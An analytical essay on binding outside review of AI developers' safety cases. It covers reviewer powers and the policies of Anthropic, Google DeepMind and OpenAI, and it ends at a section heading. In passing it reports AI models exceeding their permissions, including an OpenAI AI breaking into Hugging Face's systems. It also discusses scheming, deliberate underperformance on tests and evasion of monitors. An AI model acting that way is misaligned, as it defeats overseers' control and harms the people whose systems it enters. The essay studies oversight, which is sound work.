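# Binding outside review of AI developers' safety cases, and who then decides

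## Safety cases, the people who decide on them, and what "binding" can mean

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way. Operators in nuclear power and aviation have long relied on them. From about 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began using safety cases to help decide whether to train a model, use it internally or release it to the public. The company that writes the argument usually also decides whether it is good enough. Some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, now want an outsider to have the power to block that decision. Others fear that a company will take less care once an outsider has approved its work, or will point to the approval when something goes wrong.

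*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim that the developer has to establish, usually that some risk stays below a stated level. The argument is the reasoning that leads from what the developer knows to that claim. The evidence is the test results, expert opinions and other records that support the argument. The scope is the setting in which the case applies: who may use the model, with what safeguards, and for how long. Test results or a checklist of good practices alone do not make a safety case, because they lack an argument that the system is safe. The reader is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument persuades them otherwise.

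*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses "acceptably safe" where Buhl and colleagues write "safe enough". Under either standard, somebody has to accept the risk that remains.

### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to anyone who opens a free online account. The developer claims that the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year, a figure from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues. It argues from inability, meaning that the model cannot cause harm on that scale even if someone tries to use it to do so. To support this, the developer lists the dangerous things the model would have to be able to do, such as guiding an untrained person through the laboratory steps of making a pathogen, and shows that it cannot do them.

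The evidence on that item is a trial (the numbers are invented). One hundred volunteers use the model and another hundred use an ordinary search engine. Fourteen of the model users complete a harmless stand-in task, compared with eight of the search engine users. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the model at least doubles the success rate. The success rate is only 1.75 times as high with the model, so the developer concludes that the model is below this threshold and proposes to release it. As in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the scope includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software people build around the model. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

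Real documents of this kind are much longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a later one is that Anthropic's own list of dangers is sufficient. Some claims are split into sub-claims, each with its own evidence.

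### Four things a reviewer can judge

A reviewer who disagrees with the release in the example could be disagreeing about quite different matters.

The most straightforward questions are factual, such as whether fourteen people finished the task, or whether the trial understated what a skilled user could get from the model because the volunteers didn't know how to use it well. Answering them requires access to the raw data and perhaps to the model itself.

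A reviewer may accept every number and still reject the reasoning. Success at a harmless stand-in task may be weak evidence of success with a real pathogen. A result about untrained people does not rule out that the model helps a trained biologist. Going from "the model does not double the success rate" to "less than one in ten million per year" is an even larger inference, and no trial of two hundred people could justify it alone.

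The next step is the threshold determination, in which the developer decides whether a model has reached the level that triggers duties under its own policy. The observed ratio of 1.75 is below 2, but with samples this small a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to about 4. The data are therefore consistent with a model that gives no help and with one that nearly quadruples the success rate. Whether such a result counts as "not reached" depends on who has to prove what, and a policy may leave that open. When Anthropic (2026) determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Vague wording makes thresholds even harder to apply. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects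 complaints about this, including that observers could reasonably differ over what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. It also cites a British government recommendation that thresholds be testable enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them.

The last question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A threshold of one in ten million per year is a choice, and so is counting deaths but not, say, economic damage. Expertise in biology or machine learning helps a reviewer estimate the risk, but it doesn't give the reviewer special standing to decide how much of it the public should bear in exchange for a useful product.

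A reviewer may object on one of the last two matters but not the other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer with a veto over threshold determinations might have acted on that finding, while one with a veto over unacceptable risk would have had no grounds to. If a law or contract gives a reviewer power over "the safety case" without saying which matters that power covers, it is unclear whether the reviewer could act in such a case.

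### How much force a review can have

Buhl and colleagues describe three steps: the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator decides. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides. How much the reviewer's opinion counts in the decision can vary a great deal, as the example shows.

| Force of the review | What it would mean in the example | Who settles whether the model goes out |
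|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The reviewer tells the developer in confidence that the trial is too small | The developer |
| Published opinion | The reviewer publishes the same criticism | The developer, in view of customers, staff and politicians |
| Duty to answer | The developer must reply in writing before release, but may refuse to run a larger trial | The developer, on the record |
| Veto | The reviewer stops the release and cannot order a different one | Both, since release needs the consent of each |
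| Substituted decision | The reviewer rules that only vetted laboratories may use the model | The reviewer |
| Reversal after release | The reviewer orders the developer to withdraw a model already in use | The developer at first, then the reviewer |

A veto is the weakest power that makes a review binding, in the sense that the institution must follow the result. A duty to answer requires the developer to follow a procedure but leaves it free to decide the outcome. That duty can still matter, because a written refusal to run a larger trial would embarrass the developer after an accident.

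Vetoes differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the reviewer has thirty days to object and doesn't, the developer can release the model, even if it is dangerous. If the developer needs the reviewer's consent, an overworked or underfunded reviewer can hold up a harmless model for months without finding fault with it.

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anybody may hold a copy, and no order to the developer can bring those copies back. Binding review of such a model therefore has little effect unless it happens before release. Even a review before release may come too late for dangers that arise during training or use inside the company.

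### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the power to make a decision or to stop one. Responsibility is the duty to do work properly, regardless of who makes the final decision. Accountability means having to answer for a decision afterwards and bear the consequences, legal or otherwise, if it was wrong. In the example, the staff who ran the volunteer trial are responsible for its quality, the chief executive has the authority to release the model, and the company may have to answer in court to people the model harms.

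A veto divides authority between the developer and the reviewer, but does not by itself settle who is accountable or liable for a release. The developer can no longer release a model alone, but the reviewer cannot release one at all, so every release is still the developer's choice. By that reasoning, the developer should remain fully accountable. Its accountability may erode anyway, because it gains a new defence in court and in the press by showing that the reviewer consented, while the reviewer may bear no liability for consenting. The problem is worse when the reviewer substitutes its own decision for the developer's, since the developer can then truthfully say that it did not choose the outcome.

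One worry is that developers assess themselves. A developer holds most of the evidence, sets the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, and earns money if it decides the model has not. Pistillo reports the criticism that outsiders cannot verify developers' safety policies, partly because the policies are vague and partly because they differ too much between companies to compare. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts warned that the demands of a stock-market listing could impair decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

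The other worry is that a developer will hide behind the reviewer's approval. Its staff would write the case to get past the reviewer, stop looking for problems once the reviewer is satisfied, and blame the reviewer if something goes wrong. Safety cases carry this risk even without a veto. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who say safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and hard to review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. If a reviewer lacks the staff or access to find the flaws, its approval adds to the false assurance. How far a developer would come to rely on that approval depends largely on how much it would help the developer in court and with the public.

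Giving outside reviewers more power helps with the problem of self-grading but may make the hiding worse. The companies' own policies partly show how much power outside reviewers have today and who holds authority inside the companies.

### Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, where Buhl works, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with conditional ones. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor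 will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if all competitors at that level can show strong safety arguments of their own. Otherwise, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one. Its reason is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace.

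Anthropic's closest document to a safety case is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. Presumably either of them can say no, but the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. They then share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

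The board and the Trust must themselves approve the report in one situation, when a decision to go ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This argument can justify almost anything if every company makes it, so it makes sense to require more people's approval. But Anthropic's management writes the report, so it is the first to characterise the argument in it.

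The Trust is partly internal and partly external to Anthropic. Announcing the appointment of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke to the Trust in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. NPR reports that the Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, which gives it influence over the people who oversee the chief executive. However, all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. Replacing directors is also a slow way to influence a release decision that may take a week.

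Outside reviewers contribute to this process by publishing their opinions. Under the policy, they receive a private, almost unredacted version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish a commentary within thirty days on whether the information is sufficient, how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. They must keep confidential information private but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Reviewing organisations must not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve their selection. Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the Trust can also demand a public or private review on its own initiative.

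Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and wants these opinions to carry "significant weight" with the public and its employees. The policy does not require the company to follow a reviewer's opinion or respond to it in writing. The timing further limits reviewers' influence. The report goes to the board and the Trust after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and reviewers get it within a week of that, though the company hopes to move outside review ahead of the board's. Anthropic can also release a model between these periodic reports. It produces a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy does not require outside review of that analysis.

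A full outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the cuts go that far. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so whether Anthropic must submit to review depends on its own judgment of the model.

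Anthropic has changed that threshold. It is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Version 3.4 clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically while overall progress stayed level or slowed. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. METR later found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed as of a date one week after the revision took effect. This clearly illustrates the problem of self-grading, because Anthropic wrote the test, changed it and judged whether it had been met, though it does not prove bad faith.

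*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company determined on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. This leaves a gap in the rule on outside review, which refers to reports that cover a highly capable model, because a forecast about future models may not make any present model highly capable. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

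Anthropic writes in the same policy that the best way to govern the whole industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. This recommendation goes well beyond what Anthropic has accepted for itself, and the company adds that it cannot commit alone to its industry-wide recommendations.

### Google DeepMind

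Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies on the forum LessWrong, reproduces this rule. The framework's examples of such bodies are the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

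All three councils are part of Google, and the words "such as" before their names let Google choose among them or use another body. A council that has to approve a response plan can refuse, so on paper there is an internal veto over the plan. The veto doesn't cover the earlier finding that the model has reached the alert threshold. If the person responsible for that finding wrongly concludes that the model hasn't reached it, no plan goes to any council. The rule gives outside reviewers no part in the approval.

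### OpenAI and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's own policy on severe risks is the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new document covers models that OpenAI has released. In some cases it also covers models used only internally, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company stated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

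Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff evaluates models and reports to the leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. In the April 2025 edition, the leadership may accept or reject the group's recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. The group may ask outside experts for their opinion, which it treats as one input to its advice. Outside reviewers therefore advise the group, which then advises the leadership.

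A chain of this kind can still end in a refusal. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but news broke on 28 September that it had halted the release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised, and reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) identifies the specific problem as the model's failure to keep reliably to its permissions in internal tests.

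The episode is evidence against the strongest form of the self-grading worry, that a company with a product ready to sell will always find its own safety case adequate. OpenAI gave up a planned release even though no outsider could have forced it to. The episode is weaker evidence that the chain works in general. OpenAI had admitted that summer that its AI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so the harm another failure could do was unusually easy to see. The public is also more likely to hear about a refusal of this size than about a doubtful approval, which may leave no trace outside the company. KTVU did not say which person or committee made the decision. The researchers clearly had a say, but how far anyone should rely on the same chain next time depends a good deal on whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the halt and whether the leadership needed persuading.

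In November, Anthropic also chose not to proceed, postponing the initial training of its next model from that month to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any incident had prompted the delay and said the company had raised its own standards for starting training. As at OpenAI, the people who stopped the work can restart it when they judge that the standard is met. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing. According to Mathur's summary, regulators would be able to block training and use inside the company as well as commercial release.

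## Outside reviews at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months looking for flaws in it, or roughly four person-months in total. They published the results in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The company's own summary of the model dates from June 2025, so the review came too late to affect the release.

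### Google DeepMind's case, seen from outside

The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The first step is the claim that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of the setting it works in. The second step is to argue from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both steps hold, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, so nobody has to prove the harder claim that its aims are good.

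The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety arguments. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, had helped develop it. They split the case into claims, reasoning and evidence, and searched each part for "defeaters", reasons it might fail. Under this method, a case is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. The reviewers read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. They set out to show that the model was unsafe, to counter the developer's wish to find it safe.

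Barrett and colleagues had difficulty with the first sentence of the argument because Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The company had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that a developer must still say what scale of harm its case covers, and they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

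The scope of the safety case was also unclear. It applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that people connect to it, or whether the case covered a human misusing a scheming model. They also found no explanation of when the case would stop being valid, although situational awareness makes a model more useful and the company has commercial reasons to increase it.

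Even after reading the company's safety framework and its summary of the model, they could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a piece of research. This affects how much their criticisms count, because they judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision. A missing hazard analysis is a serious fault under that standard but would be unremarkable in a research paper.

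Their most interesting objection is to the first step of the argument. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision stops nearly all human employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis behind this, and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, and both incidents were accidents, while the safety case is about deliberate sabotage. Still, CrowdStrike shows that one change through a privileged channel can be enough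 to cause severe harm. A saboteur with access to such a channel might need to get past its supervisors only once, which takes less skill than deceiving them for months.

On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performs poorly on those tasks. They thought the tests gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacks the abilities in real use, partly because Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

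The reviewers write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Instead, they spent much of their time reconstructing information the company may already have had on file. They also recommend that developers continue to write their own safety cases and take responsibility for them.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He also pledged that Anthropic would unilaterally take in embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's stock-market filing that it would carry out the rest of the plan only if the whole industry did.

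The terms followed on 15 October. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, there are three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

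METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, though it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

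These terms appear to result from some bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the matter then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

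The first tier is much weaker. It includes SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological threats, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The chapter discloses that for eleven months, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon were not running on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) considers this the most serious disclosure in the report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its judgement of a chapter that reports Anthropic's own failure. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

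Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. METR has some protection because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (2026). But it accepts free use of the companies' models, and its work depends on the companies granting it access again.

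### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated AI research before METR had an office at Anthropic. Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By then the models were scoring so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer very informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR did not think this adequately supported the company's conclusion. When METR published its original and updated reviews in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated review. The criticism therefore appears to have affected how Anthropic argued, although Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for months.

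The dispute over the August report is about the threshold for automated research, specifically whether the pace of progress has doubled. Anthropic defines a doubling as two normal years of progress in one. In the policy's example, the computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Because these gains compound, a company would need a gain of roughly 81 times (9 × 9) in one year to have doubled its pace.

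Besides the plausible link to automated research, the pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and double the fastest pace it has sustained without them over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to lead to greater acceleration if it continues.

The report, which Anthropic published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that things other than AI had caused the speed-up during 2025, but believed its models had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, described "noticeably less conviction" than before.

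METR read the unredacted version and published its review on 5 November. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In the example above, that would mean a gain of about 76 times in a year, when the threshold requires 81. METR called a crossing by 15 July plausible, but said most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view.

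The two organisations therefore disagreed less about the determination than the headlines suggest. They disagreed more sharply about disclosure. The public report gave the figure only as "less than a factor of 2", which would also be true of 1.2, so its readers could not know that Anthropic's own figures put it at 1.97. No measurement in this field is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. The policy doesn't specify what Anthropic should conclude when the evidence fits both answers, and the company chose the one in its own favour.

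METR could doubt Anthropic's finding on the threshold and still agree that catastrophic risk was low, because the threshold measures how fast new models are arriving. The models of 15 July could be safe enough to use even if their successors arrive so fast that there is little time to check them.

#### Eleven weeks of internal data

On the same day, METR published a second, larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal test scores, data on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

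The main published evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's access affected this figure. Anthropic had recently published an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to about 1.9 once METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Nobody outside the company could have made this calculation without access to those models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three such models from the second half of 2026.

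METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) that METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive on average. METR warns that such self-reports are hard to interpret. A twelvefold gain per person is also hard to reconcile with a twofold gain for the company, unless much of the extra work matters little or is held up by something else.

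After reading her colleagues' study, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed the threshold. She wrote in November, using evidence up to October, so her view is compatible with most researchers' view of mid-July.

The strongest criticism Rodriguez found came from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came out of a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argues that, after allowing for this jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. On the policy's scale, this would be a gain of about 22 times in a year, far below the threshold. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the scores, which were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted.

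METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before October 2025, the baseline for its comparison, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speedup. This matters more for the threshold than for METR's general warning, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has made without much help from AI, and METR's baseline may not fit that description.

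#### What Anthropic redacted, and its reply

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public, and according to METR, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the forecasts for future models and the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. It printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its summary, published in German translation by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

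These redaction powers were broader than the "narrowly defined" ones of October. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said the study began well before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it. The November report is therefore a poor test of the new terms, and it is not yet known how narrow the redactions will be when METR's embedded staff find something equally sensitive.

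In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that many of METR's findings matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He did not dispute the other findings. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drove the speed-up could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would make the danger worse. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under its policy.

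The second ground is serious, because evidence that a company has found a faster way to build AI will usually reveal something about how it did so. But Anthropic could make the same argument about every future review of this threshold, and the public would then never see the evidence for the determination that matters most. One answer is to show the evidence to more people who can keep it secret. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

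#### Did the review change any decision?

Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might fail to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet DoNews, Anthropic also stated in the 2 November amendment that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors autonomously without substantial human oversight. It was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. The determination that it had met the threshold followed on 10 November.

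METR's study had ended on 29 October, and Anthropic had to read the report to redact it. Anthropic therefore probably knew METR's conclusions by 2 November, and they may have contributed to its determination. But Anthropic already had the underlying data, and its position was changing before METR published anything. It had another reason to be careful, since investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

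Outside review shows no effect on the decision to release models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one model, on 9 November, four days after METR's two reports. Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold "uncertain" but did not treat that doubt as a reason to wait. METR had found the risk from the July models low, and nothing it had written required Anthropic to hold Mythos 5.2 back. When Anthropic later postponed training its next model to January, Amodei attributed the delay to the company's own raised standards.

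Anthropic's policy lists measures the company plans to take internally if the threshold is met. One is ambitious research into security against the best-equipped attackers. Another is an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Reports on this work are to undergo outside review. The policy sets no date by which the measures must be in place.

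### OpenAI's pilot and its four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's September pledge by also promising independent evaluators employee-level access. In a pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had already tested the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models. They found weaknesses, which OpenAI has reportedly patched.

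On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the terms in a commentary. OpenAI says the assessors will have access to unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible, as each project requires. The first projects focus on models during training and internal use and are meant to complement OpenAI's own safety cases.

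Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has the broadest assignment. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

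This comes close to reviewing a safety case claim by claim. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake published as fact. It also means that if an employee tells Apollo about a problem that left no written trace, Apollo can't include it in the report without OpenAI's agreement.

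METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed more, a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. A second project, on monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

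Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check whether trained models behave as intended. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

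Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they break Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin finds METR's assignment extremely narrow but considers the projects a reasonable first step. OpenAI says that norms for embedded assessments do not exist yet and that it published its procedures partly to help develop them. This is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it does not explain why the announcement left out Altman's pledge. OpenAI has not said when employee-level access will follow.

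Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed went further and called the terms a retreat from that pledge. All three had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in their access, and that no colleague he asked had a good answer for why such talks were necessary after Altman's public promise. The researchers argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

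The three employees link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says they shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Both accounts could be true, because the same conversation can help an evaluator and break a confidentiality rule. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, but the published facts don't show whether these were leaks. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. This is a particular problem for Apollo because two of its four claims concern training and internal use, where staff often know things that aren't in the records.

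### The White House Accord and the force of a public promise

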